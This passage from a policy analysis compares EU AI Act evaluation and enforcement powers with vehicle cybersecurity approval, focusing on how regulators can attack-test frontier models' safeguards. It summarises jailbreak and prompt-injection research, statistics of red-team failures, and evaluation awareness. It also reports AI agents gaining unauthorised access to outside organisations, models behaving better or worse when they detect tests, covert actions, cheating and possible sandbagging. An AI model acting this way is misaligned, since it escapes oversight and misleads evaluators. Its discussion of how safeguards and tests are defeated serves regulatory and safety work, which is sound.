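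The provider of the virus filter has answered every question, so it could dispute the compliance ground by arguing that the information is sufficient, even if the answers describe little testing. The Office would reply that it still cannot tell whether the filter is robust. Investigating on the ground of systemic risk avoids this dispute because that ground does not depend on how well the provider answered.

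A European Commission procedural regulation, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), lets the evaluators request access to a model through an API (the interface through which other software sends inputs to it), its source code, its weights, the computers that host it, and the means to inspect and change its state while it runs. The Commission can demand every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also set a minimum speed for this access, because an automated attack may need many thousands of attempts and a slow connection could prevent them.

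The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, to the extent necessary to protect the evaluation. A provider that could watch the attack might block the successful inputs within hours and then report that the weakness no longer existed. It might also learn to recognise the regulator's accounts and apply a stricter filter to them, much as Volkswagen's software recognised the emissions test. Disabling the logs makes both harder but doesn't guarantee that the evaluators receive the same system as the public, so it would help if they repeated their best attacks through an ordinary customer account.

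The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It may choose them through a call for applications, from a standing list, through public procurement or directly from the scientific panel. When it judges an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, management or staff, and any contracts with the provider, or with another provider, over at least the preceding 12 months. These ties don't automatically disqualify an expert. A strict ban might exclude many of the best attackers, since frontier model companies are the obvious customers for people who know how to break such models. The provider can object to an expert in writing, but the regulation gives it no veto.

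These rules do not require the evaluators to attack anything, so an evaluation could leave the filter untested. The Commission has the legal power to test a provider's robustness claim thoroughly, but can choose whether to use it.

### Measures and fines

Suppose the evaluators find a universal jailbreak for the virus filter. If an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission ask the provider to reduce that risk. The Commission can also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Commission may first hold a structured dialogue, a formal discussion in which the provider can offer commitments, and can then make those commitments binding. The provider might, for instance, commit to a new filter and a second outside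 attack on it.

Whether an AI model can be recalled depends on how the provider released it. A provider that runs its model on its own servers can withdraw it from every user in an afternoon, whereas a car maker has to bring in the cars or update them one by one. If the provider has published the weights, it cannot retrieve the copies.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider for breaking the rules, giving a false or incomplete answer to a request, or ignoring a measure under Article 93. The fine can be up to 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing access for an evaluation is also an offence in itself. The Commission can therefore fine a provider for refusing access without having to prove that the filter is weak.

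A fine of 3% of annual turnover equals about eleven days' revenue. Delaying one model seldom costs a provider all its revenue, because it keeps selling older ones, but a provider in a close race might still risk the fine for a few months' lead. Having to withdraw the model would cost it much more than the fine.

Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The provider may have replaced the filter by then, but the Commission can still fine it for the old one and generally has five years to do so. An information request restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time in court.

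The procedural regulation lets the Commission take interim measures in urgent cases. Even before opening proceedings, the Commission can order a provider to keep a model off the market if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence suggests at first sight that the provider has broken the Act. This is the power over models that comes closest to a vehicle authority's power to refuse approval. But a vehicle authority can refuse because the maker has supplied too little information, whereas the Commission needs evidence of an infringement and of urgency.

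### What the Commission has done since August 2026

Before the powers began, the Commission depended on the companies' consent. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported in May 2026 that OpenAI had offered access to a new model for cyber security work. The Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, but had not obtained access. By then the British AI Security Institute had tested Mythos directly, but no EU body had. According to Stan, Anthropic and the Commission agreed on access in June.

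Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that the AI Office has described "technical compliance dialogues" as its preferred initial tool, with its formal powers held in reserve in case a dialogue fails to settle a concern.

The Commission nonetheless turned to those powers quickly. Mätzler dates the first requests for information to 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported them that week, after an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, she later said the Commission had questioned about ten companies on safety, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese firms, and about twenty on copyright and training data. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts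 With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) notes that some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

It is not entirely clear how binding these letters were. Mondaq describes requests to model providers as legally binding, but Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Act's separate rules for AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request, although the Commission can fine it for a misleading reply. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon in November that the companies had answered, so the question has had little practical effect so far.

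The safety questions covered security, testing by outside experts, and monitoring models after release. The Commission enclosed guidance on how to conduct external evaluations. Virkkunen said that the models have become harder to assess and that assessing them now requires great expertise and enough time. For robustness, this guidance may be the most useful part of the exercise, since the Code of Practice leaves open whether outside evaluators have to attack a safeguard. However, when the Commission asks a company how it used external experts, it gets the company's description of what they did.

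The next questions concerned real incidents. During tests in the summer, about 700 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had taken part in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies gave the Commission documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 6 November it sent both companies further questions. According to Uuk, these covered how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected, how the companies had changed their safety practices, and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor.

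Virkkunen said the Commission asked further questions because, although both companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, it still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also reports her remark that the companies themselves sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. In those cases, a regulator cannot learn what happened from the company's account.

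The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. Because the agents escaped during tests, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers the incidents. Constantin reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that it could treat the escapes as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Much adversarial testing also happens before release, so if the exemption is read broadly, the Commission could judge the report of a test but do little about how the company conducted it.

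In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier reminded providers that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models "in extreme cases", according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). It had done none of these by early December. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* then reported plans to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January, while a Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. No Article 92 evaluation or qualified alert seems to have become public.

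In late 2026, the public evidence about the robustness of frontier models still came from providers and outsiders, and none of it came from the Commission's own tests. This record does not show that the Commission is unwilling to attack a model, because four months is a short time and Article 92 suggests asking questions before testing when the concern is compliance.

### Who could carry out an attack

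The AI Office had 140 staff shortly before the powers began, and 40 of them worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, supports the Commission. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that in August the Commission named Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser. His tasks include supporting the testing of models. Most members of the scientific panel work in academia. At a special meeting on 9 October, the panel discussed losses of control over models and the difficulty of monitoring them, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page.

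The Office also buys in expertise. According to the European Commission's AI Act help site, the Office's call for tenders on technical assistance for AI safety includes a lot devoted to evaluating agents. An outsider cannot tell from a tender how many attackers the Office can call on today, because it shows only what the Office wants to buy.

A rough estimate suggests that forty people would be enough to test providers' safeguards. Suppose that ten providers each submit two reports a year, and that the Office assigns four people to attack the safeguards behind each report for 20 business days, as in the Code's example. The attacks would take 10 × 2 × 4 × 20 = 1,600 working days a year, less than a fifth of the roughly 8,800 days that forty people work.

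The estimate is optimistic because it assumes that these forty people can attack a frontier model competently. Many of them were presumably hired to read reports, negotiate with companies or write guidance, and they still have that work to do. Even so, the estimate suggests that the Office lacks skilled attackers more than it lacks staff. With a handful of specialists, it could attack two or three models a year, and providers would not know in advance which ones.

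### The two regimes compared

This comparison is between UN Regulation No. 155 for vehicles and the framework for AI models, which combines the AI Act, the Code for providers that follow it, and the Commission's powers.

| | Approved vehicle | General-purpose model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | The maker tests whether its security measures work. The authority or its technical service must test whether they are present, and may go further. | The provider must. Outside evaluators must test the model too, with exceptions. The Commission or its appointed experts may. |
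| Threat list | Seven groups of threats, mostly intrusions, plus any other relevant risk | Four kinds of harm, plus other systemic risks that the provider identifies, but no list of attacks |
| Access for the public side | A vehicle of the type, the maker's documents, and further material open to inspection | Anything up to weights, source code and employee-level access, if the Commission demands it |
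| Timing | Before sale, then a yearly report from the maker | The provider tests before release. The Commission mostly acts afterwards. |
| Amount sampled | Some of the documented measures, with a focus on high risks | At least five random input-output pairs per relevant evaluation in the provider's report. The Commission's own testing has no minimum. |
| Who sees the results | The authority, and other authorities through a secure database | The AI Office and any appointed experts. The public sees a summary where safety requires it. |
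| Consequence of failure | No approval and no sale. Later, the maker can lose its certificate and approvals. | Fines, required safeguards, restriction, withdrawal or recall |

Vehicle approval is stronger when the regulator does not act, because the car stays off the market and the maker has every reason to supply what the authority wants to see. An AI model remains on sale if the Commission does nothing, so its provider is under no such pressure. The vehicle authority must also test something for every type it approves, whereas a provider could operate for years without the Commission testing a single input.

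The AI Act is stronger once the regulator decides to act. Its evaluators can examine the model's internals, work unobserved and choose their own methods, and unlike the Italian testers, they have no fixed timetable. A single regulator supervises providers across the EU, so a provider can't look for a more lenient one in another member state. All copies of a hosted model ordinarily have the same weights, so an attack that succeeds on one usually works on the rest, whereas a vehicle inspector learns only about the measures in the sample.

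A regulator could combine these strengths by requiring independent evaluators to attack each model, with the Commission's level of access, before it goes on sale. This would delay releases and probably lead to an argument about every model that failed. Providers would also object that an authority with few skilled attackers would hold up the whole industry. Vehicle authorities avoid that problem partly because their own tests are so undemanding.

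### Does the lesson from vehicles apply to models?

The experience with vehicles suggests a pessimistic forecast for the AI Act. As an argument, it runs as follows.

1. The maker largely decides which attacks its product has to withstand.
2. The authority does not have to attack the product.
3. Few other people attack the product and give the authority their results.
4. The authority will therefore often accept robustness claims that nobody has seriously tried to break.

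Most attacks in the largest study of production cars failed, so the vehicle record does not show that approved cars are easy to fool. It also can't show that frontier AI models are easy to fool.

The claim about the maker's choice also applies, with little change, to AI models. The Code calls for stronger attacks than Regulation No. 155 does, but each provider still writes its own scenarios.

The claim about the authority also holds for models as a matter of law. But the Commission could attack a model with far better access than a vehicle inspector usually gets, and a provider that fears this has a reason to attack its own safeguards first. This deterrent depends on providers believing that an evaluation might happen, and they will stop believing it if the Commission only sends letters for several years. One well-conducted evaluation, even of a model that passed, would probably strengthen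 the deterrent more than another round of questions.

The analogy is weakest where it assumes that few outsiders attack. A researcher who wants to fool a car needs the car, an empty car park and several hours, but anyone with an account can try to jailbreak a public chatbot. If a model gains a million users on its first day and one in ten thousand tries to get past the filter, a hundred people attack it that day. Some of them publish what works. The provider can also record every attempt made through its service, and the Commission can request those records. The lesson is therefore much weaker for common jailbreaks, because users will soon test the provider's claim.

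It helps much less with the most dangerous uses. Someone who obtains instructions for growing a virus has every reason to keep quiet, and the provider will find the exchange in its logs only if something flags it as harmful. The filter did not, or the attack would have failed. Public attackers also begin after release, when a success can already do damage. Some of the most capable models never reach the public. Anthropic at first restricted Mythos Preview to selected technology partners and security companies, so outsiders could not attack it, which strengthened the case for testing by an authority.

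Approved cars also receive software updates, but an AI provider may retrain its model or adjust its filter many times a year, and each change can reopen a weakness that testers had closed. An attack record covers only the version that the testers attacked. If the provider relies on that record for later versions, its claim about them is untested, however good the original testing was. Fast updates do help, because a provider can repair a filter much sooner than a car maker can modify a fleet, but testers need to attack the repaired filter to show that it works.

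Frontier AI testing has no agreed list of attacks like the one used in vehicle approval. This weakens the comparison in one respect, because a car maker can treat a gap in the list as permission to ignore an attack, and an AI provider can't. But the vehicle list also gives an authority a clear ground for refusal if a maker ignores a listed threat, and the AI Office has no equivalent. On balance, the lack of a list strengthens the lesson, because it gives the provider more freedom to decide when it has done enough.

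The missing list would also need a different remedy for AI models. UNECE could add altered signs to its annex, and the entry would remain useful for years because the principle of the attack changes slowly. A list of jailbreaks would soon be out of date, so a rule for models would be more useful if it specified the attackers' skills, access, time and reward for success, and let them choose the attacks.

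## What an attack test can and cannot prove

Suppose the AI Office gives a team of skilled attackers a month to defeat the virus filter. If they get usable instructions past it, they have refuted the provider's claim that such people could not. One genuine success is enough, as long as they kept to the access and effort specified in the claim. Someone has to check that the success is genuine, because software often does the scoring. *AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026) describes an automated jailbreak test of 25 cases in which a language model judges, with 92% accuracy, whether each attempt worked. On average, it would get two of the 25 verdicts wrong. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) checked successful attacks by hand when they retested published defences for language models in *The Attacker Moves Second*, because automated attackers can earn a high score without achieving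 their goal.

If the attackers fail, the strength of the evidence for the robustness claim depends on who they were and how hard they tried. A team could truthfully report "no successful attacks" after a month of attempts by people who have broken similar filters, which is substantial evidence, or after an afternoon of attempts by two employees, which is hardly any. Nasr and colleagues conclude that tests cannot prove a defence robust. A tester can only try as hard as possible to break it and fail.

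### What 300 failures are worth

Even with ideal testers, a run of failures puts only a loose limit on the danger. Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance that n of them all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would make such a run less than 5% likely. The largest value they cannot reject satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so

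p ≈ 3/n

If 300 attack attempts all fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate per attempt is about 1%. At a rate of 1%, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, of succeeding at least once. The tester's 300 failures therefore cannot rule out that another attacker would very likely succeed with the same number of attempts.

To show that an attacker with 300 attempts has at most a 5% chance of succeeding, a provider must show that the success rate per attempt is below about 0.017%. Its testers would have to fail about 17,500 times in a row to establish this, and an attacker who automates attempts could make even more. If the provider relies on suspending accounts after repeated attempts, it should include that limit in its claim and let the testers attack it too.

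The same arithmetic applies to tests of how a model behaves on its own. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. Astra did so in 0% of cases. If the test had 50 runs, the true rate could still be almost 6%, and with 1,000 runs it could be 0.3%. The news site Forkast reported that in other simulations, run by the British AI Security Institute, Astra carried out supply-chain attacks, including planting malware in software repositories. The scenarios differed, so the two results do not contradict each other, but a zero in one setting is evidently a poor guide to behaviour in another. Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

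Independence is often the weakest assumption. The provider in the earlier example combined 20 harmful questions with ten jailbreaks. If its filter had blocked all 200 attempts, the formula would give an upper bound of 1.5%. But if success depends mostly on the jailbreak and very little on the question, the provider has effectively made only ten attempts. The exact upper bound is then 26%, and it applies to the next jailbreak somebody invents.

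Repeating the ten jailbreaks in the test gives a more precise success rate for them but no information about other jailbreaks. Lempinen and colleagues consider a single run insufficient because a language model can answer the same input differently each time. In *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) warn that an attack success rate is specific to one session and may not be reproducible, and they suggest deriving it from many successive runs.

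### When the attacker does not resemble the tester

The bound also assumes that future attackers will draw their attempts from the same pool as the tester, so it does not apply to attackers who use a method the tester never thought of. Scale AI compared people who spread a jailbreak over several messages with automated attacks that use a single message. The people succeeded on more than 70% of harmful requests, against defences that automated attacks had reportedly beaten at single-digit rates. A tester who had run only the automated attacks could have calculated a correct bound for them that greatly understated how often the people would succeed.

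For this reason Sinha and colleagues regard imitating real adversaries as the defining feature of red teaming. They cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on conventional cyber security teams. All the AI teams attacked an AI component, but none reported scanning the surrounding software or analysing it for vulnerabilities. The conventional teams did such work, but none reported exploiting an AI component. A real attacker takes whichever route is easier. The virus filter could withstand every jailbreak and still be useless if an ordinary software fault let some customers bypass it.

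The 84 failed runs of Wang and colleagues are good evidence that the tested cars can resist an attacker who prints stickers from the research literature, but much weaker evidence that they can resist one who buys the same car and keeps adjusting the stickers to find ones that work.

### Published defences under adaptive attack

In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tested nine image-classifier defences from a leading conference and defeated six completely and one partly. Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues defeated thirteen more. The inventors of these later defences had accepted that they should test against adaptive attackers and had tried to do so, but their attacks were too weak to reveal the flaws.

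Nasr, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues argue that language-model researchers then forgot this lesson. Developers typically tested a new defence on a fixed collection of old attacks, or ran a general-purpose attack program without adapting it to the defence. To show how much this mattered, the team retested 12 defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as an email, so that the system follows them instead of the user's.

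The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the 12 defenses, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The figures below show the share of prompt injection test cases in which the attack worked. The adaptive attacker could make up to 800 attempts at each case.

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
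| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text in the model's input | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on known attacks | 2% | 96% |
| PIGuard, protecting Gemini 2.5 Pro | Filters inputs with a separate model | 0% | 71% |
| MELON, protecting Gemini 2.5 Pro | Runs the model a second time and compares its actions | 0% | 89% |

A fixed test could overstate the robustness even of a model with no added defence. GPT-5 Mini resisted every fixed attack without one, but the adaptive attacker succeeded in 75% of cases. An authority that repeated the fixed test, as the Italian vehicle testers repeat a maker's tests, would have confirmed the perfect score.

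The team also held a contest with more than 500 participants, $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges. The contestants beat every challenge, but most individual submissions failed, and fewer than 1% worked against some combinations of model and defence. With one of the defences in place, only 0.2% to 0.3% of the submissions aimed at GPT-5 Mini succeeded. At 0.2% per attempt, 1,500 attempts have a 95% chance of at least one success, and a few hundred contestants can easily make that many. A provider could truthfully report the same contest as "99.8% of attacks blocked" or as "defence defeated". A regulator therefore has to know whether an attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeeded or the share of targets that were beaten.

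On 29 of the scenarios, the team could compare people with its automated attack. The contestants together succeeded on all 29, and the program succeeded on 69% of them. Only three contestants tried every scenario. The best of them reached 75%, and the other two did worse than the program. The comparison is rough because people put more effort into some scenarios than others, but it suggests that hiring a human red team does not guarantee a strong test.

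Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large amounts of computing power to find out whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. For a regulator, the difficulty matters too. The automated attacker typically needed 13 attempts to get past an unprotected Gemini 2.5 Pro and 46 when PIGuard was in place. The extra attempts would not stop a patient attacker, but they might help a provider that blocks accounts after 20 suspicious messages. The 12 defences included a commercial product, Google's Model Armor, but not the dedicated filters that frontier developers use to guard their own chatbots against weapons questions. The study is strong evidence about how researchers had been testing defences, but only indirect evidence about those filters. It has since passed peer review and appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

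Other teams have found the same pattern, though the size of the gap varies. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a study by Zhan and colleagues in which adaptive attackers got past eight published defences against prompt injection, each more than half the time. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites a retest of Circuit Breakers, one of Nasr's 12 defences, in which Schwinn and Geisler reached a 100% success rate by making three changes to an attack that the defence's inventors had used. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the highest success rate against each defence averaged 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones on one small model. On another small model, the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks was only 11.5 percentage points. The experimenters limited the adaptive attacks to 40 cases per model because running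 them all was too expensive. Adaptive attacks can therefore vary in strength, and a rule that merely required them would let providers choose how much to spend on them.

### Defences that held

A few defences have survived. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that tried to make a model reveal secrets and learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. The attacker launched more than 20,000 attacks against nine defensive set-ups. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that held was a filter, written in ordinary program code, that checked each answer before the user saw it. It let through no secrets in 15,000 attacks.

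The upper bound would be 3/15,000, or 0.02%, if those attacks were independent, but the attacker built each round on the last. This makes the test harder to pass than 15,000 random attempts, but the formula then gives only a rough idea of the remaining risk. The result also does not carry over to the virus filter. The experimenters knew exactly which secrets the program had to look for, whereas dangerous instructions can take countless forms and a filter has to judge their meaning.

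*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) retested a defence that also works outside the model, by controlling which actions an agent may take. The attack success rate was 4.2% before the attacker adapted and 2.6% afterwards. The result is encouraging but preliminary, because it comes from a sample of three and has not been peer reviewed.

Nasr and colleagues did not test one group of defences because their attack was bound to fail against it in most of their scenarios. In these designs, the system plans its actions before it reads any untrusted material, so hidden instructions arrive too late to change the plan. The argument for robustness rests mainly on the design, and testers only need to check that the engineers built it correctly. But many useful tasks, such as acting on whatever an email asks for, cannot be planned in advance. Nasr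 and colleagues note that these defences suit a limited range of tasks and make a system noticeably less useful.

### Testing one system and selling another

A rigorous attack test can still mislead if the provider releases a different version of the model from the one tested. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised that one of them, Maverick, ranked second on LMArena. LMArena is a public ranking in which people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Meta had submitted an experimental version optimised for conversation, as a note in its announcement mentioned, not the one developers could download. LMArena objected that Meta's interpretation of its policy did not match what it expected from providers. When LMArena ranked the downloadable version, it came 32nd.

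The LMArena votes accurately measured a Meta model that most people could not get. Volkswagen's cars behaved differently in the test and on the road, whereas Meta's case involved two different products under one name. Nobody could have discovered this by studying the votes more carefully. LMArena measures people's preferences rather than resistance to attack, but a robustness claim can have the same problem.

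A provider can end up using a weaker safeguard than the one it tested without any attempt to deceive. A strict filter blocks many harmless requests and annoys customers. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed about 74% of its ordinary tasks without a defence and 39% with the PIGuard filter in place. A provider that ran its attack test with a filter at a strict setting might relax the filter a month after launch, when customers complain. Its test report would then describe a setting no longer in use. Nasr and colleagues doubt that such filters would keep their modest robustness if they were tuned to an acceptable rate of false alarms.

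A system also changes during development. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper on filters against universal jailbreaks, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) thank British and American government institutes for attacking "various versions" of their system. This is a sensible way to improve a filter, because engineers can repair each version before the next attack, but a regulator needs to know how the final version performed under attack.

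The difference can also make a product look worse than it is. OpenAI compared Astra's 0% with 48% for its older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but tested the older model without its production safeguards. The 48% therefore does not estimate what customers experienced. Testers may have good reasons to remove safeguards, but readers need to know that they did.

A test record can deal with most of this with little effort. It can identify the exact weights by a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and list the version and settings of every filter. An inspector can repeat a few recorded attacks on the public service to check whether it responds as the tested system did. Vehicle approval has an advantage here because an inspector can examine a car from a showroom.

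### Models that recognise a test

Even if the tested and deployed systems are identical, the model may behave differently in the test because it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. In early 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in an evaluation in up to a third of the runs in one kind of test.

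That September, Apollo and OpenAI published a joint study of training against covert actions, such as secretly withholding relevant information from a user. Across 26 kinds of test, the training reduced the rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's model o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that someone was testing them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) recounts that the rate of covert actions changed when the Apollo and OpenAI researchers inserted or removed such remarks. Covert actions became rarer when the model took the situation for a test. Some of the thirtyfold reduction may therefore have come from the models getting better at spotting tests, and the reduction in ordinary use could be smaller.

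Newer models are better at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models the records of 413 tests and 333 real conversations and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each commercial family the newest model scored highest. The study does not show how often models consider the question unprompted.

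Counting how often a model remarks that it is being tested is not a reliable measure of how often it can recognise a test. The British AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested in 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. But when the institute asked the models afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of the tests and Opus 4.5 identified 12.5%. A regulator who had looked only at the remarks would have concluded that the newer model recognised tests less often.

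Later system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's tests, report high rates of test awareness. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. It also called Mythos 5's rate of awareness significant and said the model did not always verbalize it. The company has since examined its models' internal states for signs that awareness of a test influenced a specific choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found such signs in 43% of audit records for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. For GPT-6 Astra, Forkast reports that Apollo found awareness in 41.1% of samples when the model reasoned at length. Anthropic and Apollo used different methods, so their figures do not show which company's models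 are more aware.

As cheema complains, Anthropic's figures also don't show whether awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an informal experiment which suggests that a model behaves better when it recognises a test. Given a task with an opportunity to cheat, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began by mentioning that the task belonged to a benchmark. The same sentence made almost no difference for its predecessor (57% and 53%). peralice calls these results, from a couple of days' work, very tentative.

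OpenAI found the opposite. In November 2026, its researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations from real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Models respected the warning 61.3% of the time when they guessed the test's purpose correctly, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warning for one of those instructions. The tests matched the real cases only approximately, but the result means that a regulator cannot just assume that real conduct is somewhat worse than tested conduct.

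*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside organisation declined to give an assessment of a frontier model's conduct because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

A model's ability to detect testing is less of a problem for tests of whether outsiders can defeat a safeguard. If an attacker gets correct instructions for growing a virus, the safeguard has failed, whether or not the model detected the test. A separate filter that classifies only the text it receives should also classify the same text the same way in a test and in ordinary use.

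Refusal training is more exposed to this problem because refusing is part of the model's behaviour. When Anthropic suppressed Opus 4.6's internal signs of awareness of being tested, the model cooperated with misuse modestly more often, while most other results changed little. The system card, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, offers two explanations. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real life than in tests. Or suspecting a test may be one way it recognises a suspicious request, in which case a real attacker's request would arouse the same suspicion and the test would be fair. Testers can rely less on knowing which explanation is right if they attack the filter separately, using dangerous text from a version of the model that does not refuse.

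Evaluation awareness can also weaken a safeguard test before it begins. Li and colleagues warn that a model that recognises a test of its abilities may deliberately underperform. If a model did so on the virology questions, its provider could conclude in good faith that the virus filter hardly mattered. The Code of Practice would then allow the provider to give the attackers two days to test it instead of a month.

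## Red-team designs tried on frontier models

Four groups regularly attack frontier models: the developer's own staff, outside organisations working with the developer, government institutes, and members of the public who enter contests for prize money. They differ in how much of the system they can see, how long they work and what they gain from succeeding.

### Testing inside the company

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes several attacks by the company's own teams. The simplest used a fixed set of jailbreaks on biology, violence and cyber security, written by other AI models that had been instructed to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI tried them on Astra without the product's protective filters. Astra withstood 98.2% of the attacks in the most severe biology category and 91.5% of those on cyber security. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, withstood 10.3% and 59%.

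The choice of attacks exaggerates the difference. Suppose two models each resist 95% of a large pool of jailbreaks and fail on unrelated ones. If the testers keep only the jailbreaks that defeated the older model, the older model will score 0% and the newer one about 95%, although they are equally robust. OpenAI warns that the older models' scores do not represent ordinary use. OpenAI also took half the prompts from an attacker model that it had not used to train Astra. This makes Astra's score more credible, but the comparison with Sol is still unfair.

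OpenAI also used attackers that adapt their approach to the model's answers over several messages. It reports results for different numbers of attempts, and counts a defence as successful only if the model resists every attempt.

The most thorough in-house work, at OpenAI, attacked the complete system, including its filters. The red team could read the model's written reasoning and the internal policies behind the filters, which customers cannot see. It repeated old jailbreaks, varied them systematically and ran automated searches for new ones. One part of this work used an estimated 200,000 hours of processor time, or about 23 years on a single AI chip, counting only the model under attack. None of the old cyber jailbreaks or their variations got the model to write working attacks on ExploitBench, a benchmark of real software vulnerabilities. The search for new methods did find jailbreaks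 that got the model to help with such attacks, and OpenAI added countermeasures.

Those successes are good evidence that the attackers were competent, but the system card does not include how many jailbreaks they found or how long each one took. OpenAI withholds a fuller internal report, partly because some details could help attackers. That is a good reason not to publish a working jailbreak, but a weak reason to withhold the number of successes and the time they took, from which an attacker would learn very little.

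Anthropic releases its most capable model in two forms. The *System Card* of 1 September 2026 describes Claude Fable 5.1 as the version for general use, with additional safeguards in biology and cyber security, and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model with a different level of safeguards. A tester with access to both can run the same attack on each and measure how much protection the additional safeguards provide.

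The earlier Fable 5 had an unusual safeguard that passed any cyber security task its filters detected to the less capable Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that Fable 5 therefore performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests. An attacker who receives an answer has not necessarily bypassed the safeguard, because the answer may have come from the weaker model. Anthropic also expected Fable 5 to block legitimate work, such as authorised penetration tests, until Anthropic could limit access to users it trusts. A jailbreak that only restores this help still counts as a jailbreak, but it is much less serious than one that helps a criminal sabotage a power grid, so a count of jailbreaks is of limited use without a measure of severity.

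In-house teams know the system best and can attack it every day, but they have little incentive to delay a launch and tend to look where the company already expects trouble. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies they studied scored near zero on commitments to search for previously unknown risks.

### Outside testers chosen by the developer

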